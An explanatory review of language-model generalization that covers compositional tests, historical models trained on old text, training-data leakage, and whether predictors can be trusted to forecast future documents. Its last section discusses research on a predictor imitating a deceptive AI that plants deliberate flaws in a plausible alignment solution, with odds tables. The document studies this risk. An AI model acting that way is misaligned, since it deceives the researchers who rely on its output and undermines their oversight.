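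In another test, models had to rotate and shift strings of letters, which gives the same result in either order (APPLE becomes CCYRN). Models that had trained on only one order used it even when the problem asked for the other, so they got every answer right but every intermediate string wrong.

Models trained on four-letter strings also got almost nothing exactly right with three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four. Models trained on problems with a certain number of steps could not handle a different number. Accuracy fell when the researchers added noise to the prompt. Inserting tokens lowered accuracy more than deleting or replacing them, and noise in the letters or operation names lowered it more than noise elsewhere.

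The models learned the missing combination after a little fine-tuning on data in which it made up about 0.015% of the examples. So the networks could represent the right rule, but their original training had not led them to it.

The paper also offers a theorem that, with high probability, the expected loss on test problems is at most the training loss plus 2B × Δ and a small term for sampling error. B is the largest possible loss, and Δ, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how far the test distribution is from the training distribution. If the training source can never produce the test problems, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B, twice the largest possible loss. The theorem therefore gives no information about strictly novel prompts. It also doesn't imply that accuracy has to fall when the distribution changes, because it only sets an upper limit on the loss.

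#### Do the results apply to large models?

A model trained on only two operations on strings of letters has very little to generalize from. Large models have learned from millions of different tasks, so a critic could reasonably argue that these failures are weak evidence about how large models generalize.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their task lacks the richness of natural language, but they offer evidence that their results are general. They found the same pattern in models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, across two network designs, and in two larger models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B-Instruct, after fine-tuning them on the same kind of data. Before fine-tuning, the two larger models gave random answers, which suggests that the task was new to them.

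This is good evidence that size alone doesn't prevent the failure, but the larger models learned the task from the same narrow examples and could use the same shortcuts. The fine-tuning results don't show how a model would handle a new problem after learning step-by-step reasoning from a wide range of tasks. The reasoning model o1, for example, decoded likely messages about as well with a shift of 12 as with rot-13. Written reasoning can also work on longer problems, since Yang and colleagues' recursive models stayed accurate on calculations well beyond the training length.

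### Proofs that no document contained

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an internal model's solutions to two problems. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts calls these problems the two big open ones in optimization.

The first result concerns polyhedra, which are shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that any two corners are connected by a path along the edges, and that the number of edges needed never exceeds some fixed polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions. The model disproved this by constructing polyhedra that need longer paths. The second result is an algorithm for linear programming, the problem of finding the best values for quantities that must satisfy linear constraints. Unlike earlier efficient methods, it needs a number of arithmetic steps that does not grow with the number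 of digits in the input.

The model could not have copied these answers. Kalai led an online collaboration in 2010 that tried to prove or disprove the polynomial Hirsch conjecture (*The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, 2026). Black and Xue were still studying a variant of it in July 2026 (*Any Proof of Polynomial Hirsch Must be Completely Incoherent*). The same batch of OpenAI papers also proved the sunflower conjecture, the subject of another of Kalai's collaborations.

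These results rule out a strong reading of the "mirage" argument, in which written reasoning can only reproduce solutions like those in the training data. Even if each step of the disproof resembles known mathematics and only the combination is new, Zhao and colleagues' models failed at exactly this kind of new combination of familiar operations. Anyone who still claims that accuracy depends on distance from the training data would need a way to measure that distance before seeing whether the model succeeds.

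We learn much less from the results about what a base model does on a novel prompt. Mathematicians had written about the conjecture for years, so the correct answer was new but the prompt was not. Before November 2026, a document that claimed to settle the conjecture would most likely have contained a mistake, so even a perfect predictor of the training source would usually have continued with a flawed proof.

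In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at problems with checkable answers, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely, even if such text is rare on the web. The model can also search for a solution to a new problem by making many attempts. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, at least one of 50,000 independent attempts will succeed more than 99% of the time, but finding it among the failures requires a checker. The Hirsch disproof comes with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step, so Huiberts trusts the result without having read the argument.

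A program that picked tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000 would have about a 1 in 10^4,699 chance of writing one particular 1,000-token proof, so search alone would not find it in any feasible number of attempts. The model must already have put much of its probability on sensible steps in an argument nobody had written. This is indirect evidence of useful extrapolation, but it doesn't show how much of that ability came from predicting text and how much from later training.

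OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing time the Hirsch result took, what it asked the model to do or how much people guided the work (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*). Formal checking may not have played the same part in every result, since *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists Lean proofs for only some of the company's earlier papers. A more direct way to test the base model's contribution would be to give the base and post-trained versions of one model the same open problems, number of attempts and checker.

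## What does a model trained only on old text make of later times?

OpenAI's model could draw on years of writing about the problem it solved, and outsiders cannot check what else its training text contained. Historical language models avoid both difficulties because their developers train them only on text written before a chosen date. Whole subjects are missing from that text, along with the words people later invented for them. If a model trained on text from before 1931 writes a working computer program, it can't be recalling one. Researchers can also check its predictions about later events immediately, whereas they would have to wait a year to check a current model's version of next year's newspaper.

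In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe the largest model they knew of that was trained only on old text. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931. The researchers also trained a second model, with the same design and amount of computation, on modern web text. Talkie was about as good as the modern model at basic language understanding and arithmetic but worse on average across standard tests. The gap roughly halved when the researchers left out questions that would have made no sense in 1930.

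### Python for a model from 1930

Levine and colleagues gave a standard set of Python problems to several pairs of historical and modern models. Each prompt contained randomly chosen Python functions as examples, and the model had to write a new function from its opening line and a description in English. A model solved a problem if at least one of its 100 attempts was correct. The historical models did far worse than the modern ones, although their scores rose slowly and steadily with more training computation.

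Every correct program was either a single line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to an example. In one problem, the prompt contained a function that encodes text by shifting each letter five places in the alphabet, and the model had to write the decoder. It solved the problem by copying the encoder and changing one plus sign to a minus sign.

Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. One example is weak evidence, because the copied line can be changed in only a few places. If a model making small random changes produced this one in 2% of its attempts, it would have an 87% chance of producing it at least once in 100 attempts. But books from before 1931 explain that subtraction undoes addition and that decoding undoes encoding, so the model may have connected the word "decode" with the right change. Counting how often it made other changes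 would help decide between these explanations.

No document written before 1931 contains Python, so another model with the same loss could have completely ignored the Python examples in its prompt. Ordinary training nevertheless produced a model that could make some use of them, as even its one-line programs show.

### How surprising is the future?

Researchers can also measure how much probability a model gives to a description of a later event. They usually report this as surprise in bits per byte, which is the total loss on the description (using base-2 logarithms) divided by its length in bytes.

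Levine and colleagues measured talkie's surprise at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, made a similar comparison across several models. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English written between 1700 and 1913. They took 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. The table gives the average surprise of four base models, in bits per byte.

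| Model | Text ends | Events before the cutoff | Events after it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.65 | 1.96 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 1.46 | 2.04 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.24 | 1.60 |
| talkie | 1930 | 1.14 | 1.61 |

Talkie's increase of 0.47 bits per byte adds up to about 23 bits over a description of 50 letters, which makes the description about ten million times less probable. The curve for Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, was roughly flat over the same three centuries.

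These curves may partly reflect new vocabulary rather than a model's ability to predict events, because descriptions of later events also contain later words. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, trained small models on Polish text from 1800 to 1918 and compared the surprisal of old and new words in matching sentences. For the largest model, surprisal was about 3.1 bits per byte higher for the new words, while modern Polish models showed no such gap. A sentence about a televised debate could therefore have high surprisal even if a historical model gave the event a high probability. Luo and colleagues also included the year of each event in the text they scored, and a date such as 1964 is rare in old books.

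#### A ramp instead of a step

Luo and colleagues found that the curves begin to rise shortly before the cutoff. If surprise depended only on whether an event happened before the cutoff, they would jump at that date instead. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, investigated why the rise starts early, using a 983-million-parameter model trained on 12,262 Chinese books selected as written before 1840.

The test text was a court history compiled between 1914 and 1927, which covers the years 1645 to 1911 in order. Liu divided the model's surprise at each passage by that of a modern model, Qwen2.5-7B, because some passages are hard for any model. The resulting ratio was 38% higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820, but it climbed gradually:

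| Decade of the events | Surprise relative to the modern model |
| --- | --- |
| 1770s | 0.88 |
| 1790s | 0.95 |
| 1820s | 1.04 |
| 1830s | 1.10 |
| 1840s | 1.20 |
| 1850s | 1.31 |

The climb starts early because the court chronicles in the training corpus stop at 1820, and officials didn't compile the next emperor's chronicle until 1856. Something similar probably happens with any cutoff. People keep writing about an event for decades, so a corpus that ends in 1930 contains much less about 1929 than about 1900.

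Surprise also rose by 9% to 20% in models of old Chinese text whose training data did not end in 1840. It rose by 9% even in a model trained on a collection that included the test history. So a rise after a certain date does not show that a model's training text ends at that date.

Liu then trained two smaller models on the same books, but also gave one of them the later court records and some later books, which added 2.7% to its text. This reduced the rise from 33% to 16%. The two models stayed within 2% of each other for every decade up to the 1810s and diverged in the 1820s, where the added records begin.

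The curve therefore measures how much of the writing about a period the training text covers. Liu concludes that the curve's shape alone cannot date a model. For the same reason, it can't show how well a model foresees events. Talkie's curve may level off because the events of 1970 and 2000 are equally absent from its training text, while the rest of each description is ordinary English. A better test of foresight would pair a description of each true event with a false one in nearly the same words, such as an election result with the winner changed, and check which one the model assigns the higher probability.

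### Leaks, bad scans and modern wording

These experiments also rely on the training text stopping at the cutoff. Levine and colleagues filtered their corpus for anachronisms, but an earlier, 7-billion-parameter version of talkie could still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws he had signed. The 13-billion-parameter model also learned details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

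Later text can get into the training data through wrong catalogue dates, or through introductions and footnotes that editors added to old books. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to series that libraries had catalogued under the year of their first volume. The model could date the founding of Czechoslovakia to 1918, probably because of a mining report in a series that began in 1882. An earlier version of the model could describe the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, which appears in a congressional journal that began in 1789.

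Developers also can't simply delete every document with a late date in it, because some old texts contain such dates. Kocur found an encyclopedia in which the scanning software had misread 1289 as 1989, a loan from 1908 with payments due until 1968, and a comic story from 1905 set in 1953.

To measure leakage, Luo and colleagues asked the models about 1,744 events and counted an answer as correct if it gave the right year and a true detail not in the question. No model answered correctly for more than 0.1% of the events after its cutoff. But TypewriterLM answered correctly for at most 6.2% of the earlier events, and talkie's chat version for 34.5%. A model that recalls so little of what its training text certainly covered would also miss most of the later events that leaked into that text.

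Surprise curves can also fail to reveal later text in the training data. For the first corpus, Liu dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines, which placed the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The surprise curve did not expose the later material. Liu noticed it when the model, given a list of emperors' reign names ending with the one current in 1840, correctly began the next name. The repaired corpus still contains some later text, which none of Liu's tests on the finished model would reveal.

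#### Errors from scanning

All of talkie's training text had to be transcribed from paper, usually by software that makes many mistakes. Levine and colleagues trained models on different transcriptions of the same old texts. With the same amount of computation, models trained on ordinary scanned text reached 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic clean-up raised this to 70%. Transcription errors may therefore be part of the reason when talkie does worse than its modern twin. Newer transcription software is more accurate but sometimes inserts modern facts.

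TimeCapsuleLLM was trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, but it still sometimes writes "Digitized by Google". A next-token predictor learns to predict the files it was trained on. Here those files are scans, mostly about Victorian London, and the phrase is common in them, so writing it isn't a mistake for this kind of model.

#### Old and new wording

The wording of modern tests can also make historical models seem less capable than they are. Luo and colleagues took questions about everyday activities, such as cooking and fishing, in which a model chooses the most plausible of four endings. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite some of the questions in older prose, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth".

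| Model | Modern wording | Old wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-1900 | 32.3% | 36.0% |
| TypewriterLM | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| talkie | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.2% | 54.0% |

The rewriting was meant to keep the difficulty the same, but the modern model Qwen3-4B scored 12 points lower after it. Evidently, unfamiliar wording can lower a model's score even when the subject is familiar.

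### What the models write about the future

Liu gave the same list of reign names to Lüshi-1840, the base model trained on the repaired corpus. The model had no later names to draw on, so it added two from the previous dynasty and then returned to the beginning of the current one. Another prompt asked about a "fire-wheel carriage", a mid-19th-century word for a train. The model explained that the carriage has the force of fire and is named for it, a guess it could make from the parts of the word. Liu chose these two prompts from fourteen as illustrations.

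*Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, in The Decoder, includes a longer prediction of life in 2026 generated by Talkie's chat version. In this prediction, railways cross a Europe of a billion people, steamships connect London and New York in ten days, and people spend the winter in Paris and the summer in London.

Most of this describes things that already existed, on a larger scale, and some of it was out of date by 1930. For example, the fastest liners had already crossed the Atlantic in under five days in 1929. A likely reason is that talkie's training text covers a long period and includes older writers' descriptions of the distant future. A prompt about 2026 resembles those descriptions as much as it resembles anything from 1930.

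Another answer from the chat version was that a second world war was unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", though the answer included a warning of lasting hostility in Europe. Yet Levine and colleagues had found details of that war in the model. Its training text must have contained far more hopes for peace from the 1920s than leaked accounts of the war, and the answer reflects those hopes. So a wrong forecast doesn't prove that the training data was free of later text, and a few answers chosen for an article can't show how well the model predicts.

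#### The modern influence on chat versions

These answers also come from a post-trained model. Levine and colleagues began its post-training with old etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and letter-writing guides. But they then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its responses, and finally trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After the judging stage, the smaller talkie wrote in the style of internet lists. Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM, whose training responses could contain only words from a passage of old text, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Modern models still helped write some of the instructions and select the examples.

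*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested the base and chat versions on 866 questions drawn from texts dated 1831 to 1930. One test compared the probabilities that a model gave to authentic answers and to wrong or anachronistic ones. The talkie base model gave an authentic answer the higher probability on 39.5% of the questions with a missing phrase or sentence, compared with 18.2% for its web-trained twin. On questions of knowledge and inference, the figures were 44.0% for talkie and 34.1% for the twin.

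When the models had to write the answers themselves, the order reversed. On the missing passages, talkie's base version scored 1.5%, its chat version 6.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 93.0%. GPT-6 Astra also came closer to the style of the requested date, missing by an average of 4 years, compared with about 13 for talkie's chat version. Underwood and colleagues point out that learning only from old text doesn't teach a model to tell one decade from another. The modern models, however, exaggerated, for instance by putting "thee" and "thou" into conversations where nobody would have used them.

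### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test than Python. The test is whether a model trained only on text up to 1911 could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

Researchers can't run this test on a modern model by hiding the names. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave an open model with 20 billion parameters pairs of competing explanations, such as Einstein's relativity and the older theory of an ether. The model had to pick the one that reinterprets the evidence. It was right 87% of the time with the original names and 48% after the researchers renamed everything. Guessing would give 50%. But on relativity it stayed at 100%, because the formula (1 − v²)^(−1/2) is recognizable whatever its symbols are called.

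Two of the five pairs were invented for the experiment, so they couldn't have been in the model's training data. Renaming lowered its accuracy on those two from 83% to 25%. The original names must therefore have helped the model interpret the explanations as well as recall history, so the fall from 87% to 48% overstates how much of its success came from memory.

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) names Michael Hla's *Machina Mirabilis* as a recent attempt at Hassabis's test. Hla's model, GPT-1900, has 3.29 billion parameters and learned from text that ends in 1900, whereas Hassabis proposed a cutoff of 1911. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and had begun to connect gravity with acceleration, so a model with the later cutoff could start from those ideas. It would need German text, because Einstein published them in German. GPT-1900, talkie and TypewriterLM all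 learned mainly or entirely from English.

The existing models are also too weak for a failure to mean much. On easy school science questions, where guessing gives about 25%, Luo and colleagues measured 36.7% for GPT-1900, 43.3% for TypewriterLM and 55.8% for talkie. A success would be hard to interpret too, because a single leaked page from a later textbook could supply the answer. The person who writes the prompt can also give the answer away by choosing the few observations that turned out to matter.

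Larger models would help, but the supply of old text is limited. In April 2026 Levine and colleagues planned to release a model that summer at the level of GPT-3 (2020). They estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Underwood and colleagues still used the 13-billion-parameter talkie in their comparison that September. To match the models that now prove open conjectures, a historical model would probably also need reinforcement learning that doesn't rely on modern text.

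*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* also suggests inventing artificial worlds with hidden laws and testing whether a model can find a simple theory of them. No old book could contain the answer, and researchers could generate as many observations as they needed. They could also test the strongest current models this way, whereas the 1911 test excludes those models because they were trained on later text.

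## Can a predictor be trusted on prompts for documents that do not exist yet?

When talkie's chat version described 2026, its answer resembled how people before 1931 imagined the future. Hubinger and colleagues hope to get a real forecast from a much stronger model. A user would give it the opening of a document from a later decade, and the model would write the rest. The document might be a 2050 page from the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems do what people intend. If the forecast were accurate, people could read the research decades early. The model would have to be a pure predictor, which only estimates what text comes next and has no goals of its own.

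An earlier post by Adam Jermyn, *Conditioning Generative Models* (2022), has a more extreme example. Its prompt describes a world that bans machine learning research in 2000, spends 2% of its income on alignment and produces a verified alignment textbook in the year 4000. The prompt stops where the textbook's contents should begin.

### Why the training task is not enough

Hubinger and colleagues write that if we know only that a model learned to predict text, we can't safely use it for anything, because it "could have arbitrary behavior off-distribution". Reizinger and colleagues later called this problem non-identifiability. Because of it, Hubinger and colleagues need an additional assumption about how predictors generalize.

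Some researchers assume that the model behaves as if it had a picture of the world and of how the world produces its training text. Given a prompt, it would infer which situations most likely produced that text, then predict what would come next. Suppose the prompt reports that Evan Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he went home to his family, but if it has learned that he grew up in the Bay Area, it might treat an earthquake as a more likely reason.

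A reader objected that this was a very strong claim. A coauthor replied that the backward inference and the network of hidden variables were "just conceptual handles". The assumption is about what the model writes, regardless of how it computes the text.

Under this assumption, the model must also infer a document's date. All of its training documents were written before the data was collected, so it's unclear whether it would ever infer a later date. Hubinger and colleagues guess that current models mostly don't, and instead write what a present-day author would write under a future date.

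### Other explanations for the same words

A prompt for a document that doesn't exist yet has other possible explanations besides a present-day author. A post called "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" could be an April Fools' joke. If the corpus contains many prompts that people wrote for language models, the text could also be one of those, and the likely continuation would be more of the prompt. Similarly, a video with small violations of the laws of physics probably comes from an animated film.

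When a prompt calls for a document that does not exist yet, Hubinger and colleagues worry most that the model will predict what another AI would write. A record of an exceptionally strong chess game almost certainly came from two people in 1990, but from a program by 2022. Similarly, a brilliant solution to alignment that appears suddenly might be more likely to come from a deceptive AI than from human researchers. A model that predicted such an AI's writing could produce a plausible solution with a deliberate flaw.

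A title alone can make a failed solution the most likely continuation. Hubinger and colleagues gave a post-trained version of GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". It wrote that there is no single solution, as a real article with that heading probably would. When they added "ARC Technical Report" (ARC is an alignment research group), the model wrote an introduction that promised a full solution. They had previously used a future date in this example but dropped it because further tests did not clearly show that dates had any effect.

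### Working the odds

Bayes' rule shows how a predictor of this kind should choose between two explanations:

P(genuine | prompt) / P(staged | prompt) = [P(genuine) / P(staged)] × [P(prompt | genuine) / P(prompt | staged)]

Suppose that one document in a million reports a genuine breakthrough and one in ten thousand is a fictional or staged report of one. If both kinds are equally likely to begin with the words of the prompt, the odds are 100 to 1 that the prompt begins a fictional or staged report. A perfect predictor would then write such a report about 99% of the time, even if it could have worked out a real breakthrough.

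Adding detail to a prompt helps only if the detail is more common in genuine reports than in staged ones. Hubinger and colleagues suggest including technical reviews from other sources, news coverage and signed statements from researchers. Suppose half of genuine reports come with such material, but only one staged report in 1,000 does. Including it then multiplies the odds that the report is genuine by 500, from 1:100 to 5:1. A long and impressive abstract would help much less, because a novelist can write one too.

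Adding detail to a prompt can also raise the odds of deception, according to *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (2022). The post assumes that a deceptive AI would know what people were going to ask for and could arrange events to match. A condition that would come about naturally with probability x would then come about with probability 1 under the AI's control, so each such condition multiplies the odds of deception by 1/x.

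The table adds this third explanation to the example, with an invented prior of 10⁻⁸. The last column also adds details unrelated to quality, such as the authors' names and the city where they work, which only one in 1,000 of the remaining genuine or staged reports would match.

| Explanation | Opening only | With independent reviews | With arbitrary details too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genuine breakthrough | 1.0% | 82.0% | 4.7% |
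| Fictional or staged | 99.0% | 16.4% | 0.9% |
| Deceptive AI that matches every detail | 0.01% | 1.6% | 94.3% |

The post therefore advises people to think through a scenario in detail but put as little of it as possible into the prompt. The last column depends heavily on the assumption that the AI can match anything, and Jermyn pointed out in a comment that much of the argument does too. If the AI could match the arbitrary details no more often than anyone else, those details would not change the odds.

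#### What a date label can do

Hubinger and colleagues also suggest training the model on text labeled with each document's date and web address. A user could then write a future date in the label. In ordinary web text, a date at the top of a story is weak evidence of when someone wrote it, since novelists can choose any date. If every label in the training data were correct, a label would be much stronger evidence.

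With the numbers above, if genuine reports were always labeled correctly and only one staged report in 10,000 was mislabeled, the odds would reverse and favor the genuine explanation by 100 to 1. But labels that reliable are hard to collect, as the cataloguing mistakes in the corpora of historical models show. Labels also don't determine how a model would treat a year that appears in none of its training labels.

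### When the imagined author breaks down

All of this assumes that the model weighs explanations sensibly even when each is extremely unlikely. A low training loss is little evidence of that, because mistakes about such rare documents barely change the loss.

A reader raised a more basic objection in the comments on *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (2022). That post proposes prompting a model to simulate a world that contains a superhuman alignment researcher, and it assumes that the model can fill in an unlikely world consistently. For example, if the prompt introduces the last public broadcast before an asteroid strike, a powerful model's continuation would reflect how society had changed and when communications would fail.

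The commenter thought it too hasty to treat the output as the work of a simulated person who would keep thinking like a person in any situation. Simulating a superhuman researcher is very unfamiliar territory for the model. If the model generalizes badly there, human thought may no longer be a useful guide to what it writes. The commenter also asked whether prompts that look equivalent would produce similar or completely different advice.

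The two views predict different failures. If Hubinger and colleagues are right, the continuation of a 2050 safety paper should be coherent but wrong. It might read like a competent 2022 paper with a later date, or like a good parody. Adding evidence against the wrong explanation of the prompt should improve the continuation, while rewording the prompt without adding evidence should make little difference.

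If the predictor fails to model a coherent author, the paper it generates will probably contradict itself. It might announce one method and then report the results of another, or treat 2022 as both the distant past and the present. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning could lead to a different solution, and adding evidence would not reliably help.

In *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions* (2022), Jermyn describes how a model could write sentences that each make sense but together describe an inconsistent world. For example, if a prompt describes a history in which the industrial revolution never happened, the model might still mention airplanes later because they were so common in its training data.

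We couldn't tell from one bad answer which view is right, because weak models also contradict themselves on ordinary prompts. Researchers would have to compare unlikely conditions with ordinary ones on tasks of the same difficulty. Fluent prose wouldn't be enough to show that the model is still imagining a coherent author. Base models given oddly cut text had the opposite problem, apparently recognizing the words but replying with nonsense.

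### Few experiments vary the odds

There is very little direct evidence on whether a predictor can be trusted on these prompts. A proper test would give a model the same task under steadily less likely conditions, and few if any experiments published since 2023 do this with documents from the future. Hubinger and colleagues list such a test among their open problems. They suggest telling a model that chip production has fallen, then that every AI has melted, then that it is living in ancient Greece.

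Another proposed test is to prompt the model with a physics textbook altered so that space has seven dimensions. This would be a good test because the right answer is known. The electric field of a point charge falls with the square of the distance in three dimensions and with the sixth power in seven. The model might get this right, repeat the ordinary textbook, write science fiction, or produce text with no consistent physics.

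In their own informal tests, they asked a post-trained GPT-3.5 model whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date. From this they weakly concluded that the model treats text about the future as fiction. But it could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100. It also accepted reports of American midterm elections in years without any, and of snow in New York in July. These results fit the breakdown objection at least as well, since a model that judged authenticity consistently would not make these errors.

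#### What year is it?

The best recent evidence is on a simpler question, how closely a model's current year matches the end of its training data. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tests this with fragments such as "In 1960 there". It defines a model's current year as the first year after which present and future verb forms are more likely to come next than "was" and "were". In 13 base models, that year differed from the end of the training data by only ten months on average.

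When the prompt included a different year, models gave that year when asked for the date, with a success rate of up to 94.6% across 351 target years. The year implied by their verbs moved to the target only 1.7% of the time. A model could therefore give 2050 as the current year and still prefer "will" after "In 2045 there".

This is hard to explain as a sensible choice between a real future and fiction, because an author in 2050 and a novelist with a story set in 2050 would both write "In 2045 there was". Van Adrichem and colleagues found that the two answers depend on different mechanisms inside the network. The tenses follow the training text closely. After the last stage of pretraining, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model switched tense at 2024, the same year at which the more common tense changed in a simple count of the matching phrases in that stage's data.

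The experiment gives the breakdown view some small-scale support, because the prompt changed one part of the imagined situation but not another. But a stated year is much weaker evidence than several pages of a convincing document from that year. The researchers also did not test whether the mismatch grows as the stated year becomes less plausible.

### What defenders reply

The post's author replied to the commenter that models seem to depend less on exact wording as they get larger. A perfect model of the world would respond the same way to prompts that describe the same situation. The author also argued that if predicting text differed fundamentally from predicting the world, current models would already show the difference. This argument is weak because the difference might appear only on rare prompts.

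Jermyn's *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions* assumes that a model can handle plausible futures but not altered pasts. It therefore proposes a more modest request, a forecast of five years of research under mild conditions, such as more work on a certain problem. A user could run many such forecasts in parallel. But feeding one forecast into the next as if the research already existed would bring back the original difficulty, because five years of research appearing overnight is extremely unlikely.

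*The Case for Predictive Models* (2024) concedes that predictors may need additional training to handle unlikely events and altered pasts. It adds that only this use of predictors depends on such scenarios, and that people could also use a predictor to forecast the results of plans they were actually considering. A critic in the comments replied that the original proposal works only if models generalize by conditioning "extremely strongly". The critic added that users who chose prompts by how good the answers look would no longer know what situation the model was predicting, and would in effect be selecting for answers that impress them, as reinforcement learning does.

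#### Training on text in order

The most concrete reply is to train the model on documents in order of date, as Hubinger and colleagues suggest. The model would then practise predicting later documents throughout its training. Li and Flanigan (2024) took a related approach in *Future Language Modeling from Temporal Document History*, using a history of dated texts to model later ones. Their models predicted the later texts better than strong language models that did not account for time.

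That is evidence that dates contain useful information about what people will write next, but it is weaker evidence about a page from 2050. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a model trained in chronological order would mostly practise predicting a very short time ahead, and that large gaps in the data would lengthen the predictions but leave few examples. A chain of short forecasts might reach further, but the later forecasts would have the model's own predictions in their prompts instead of real documents. Training in chronological order also doesn't make a breakthrough more likely. If most reports of solved problems have been wrong in every year so far, a well-trained forecaster should predict that the next one will be wrong too.
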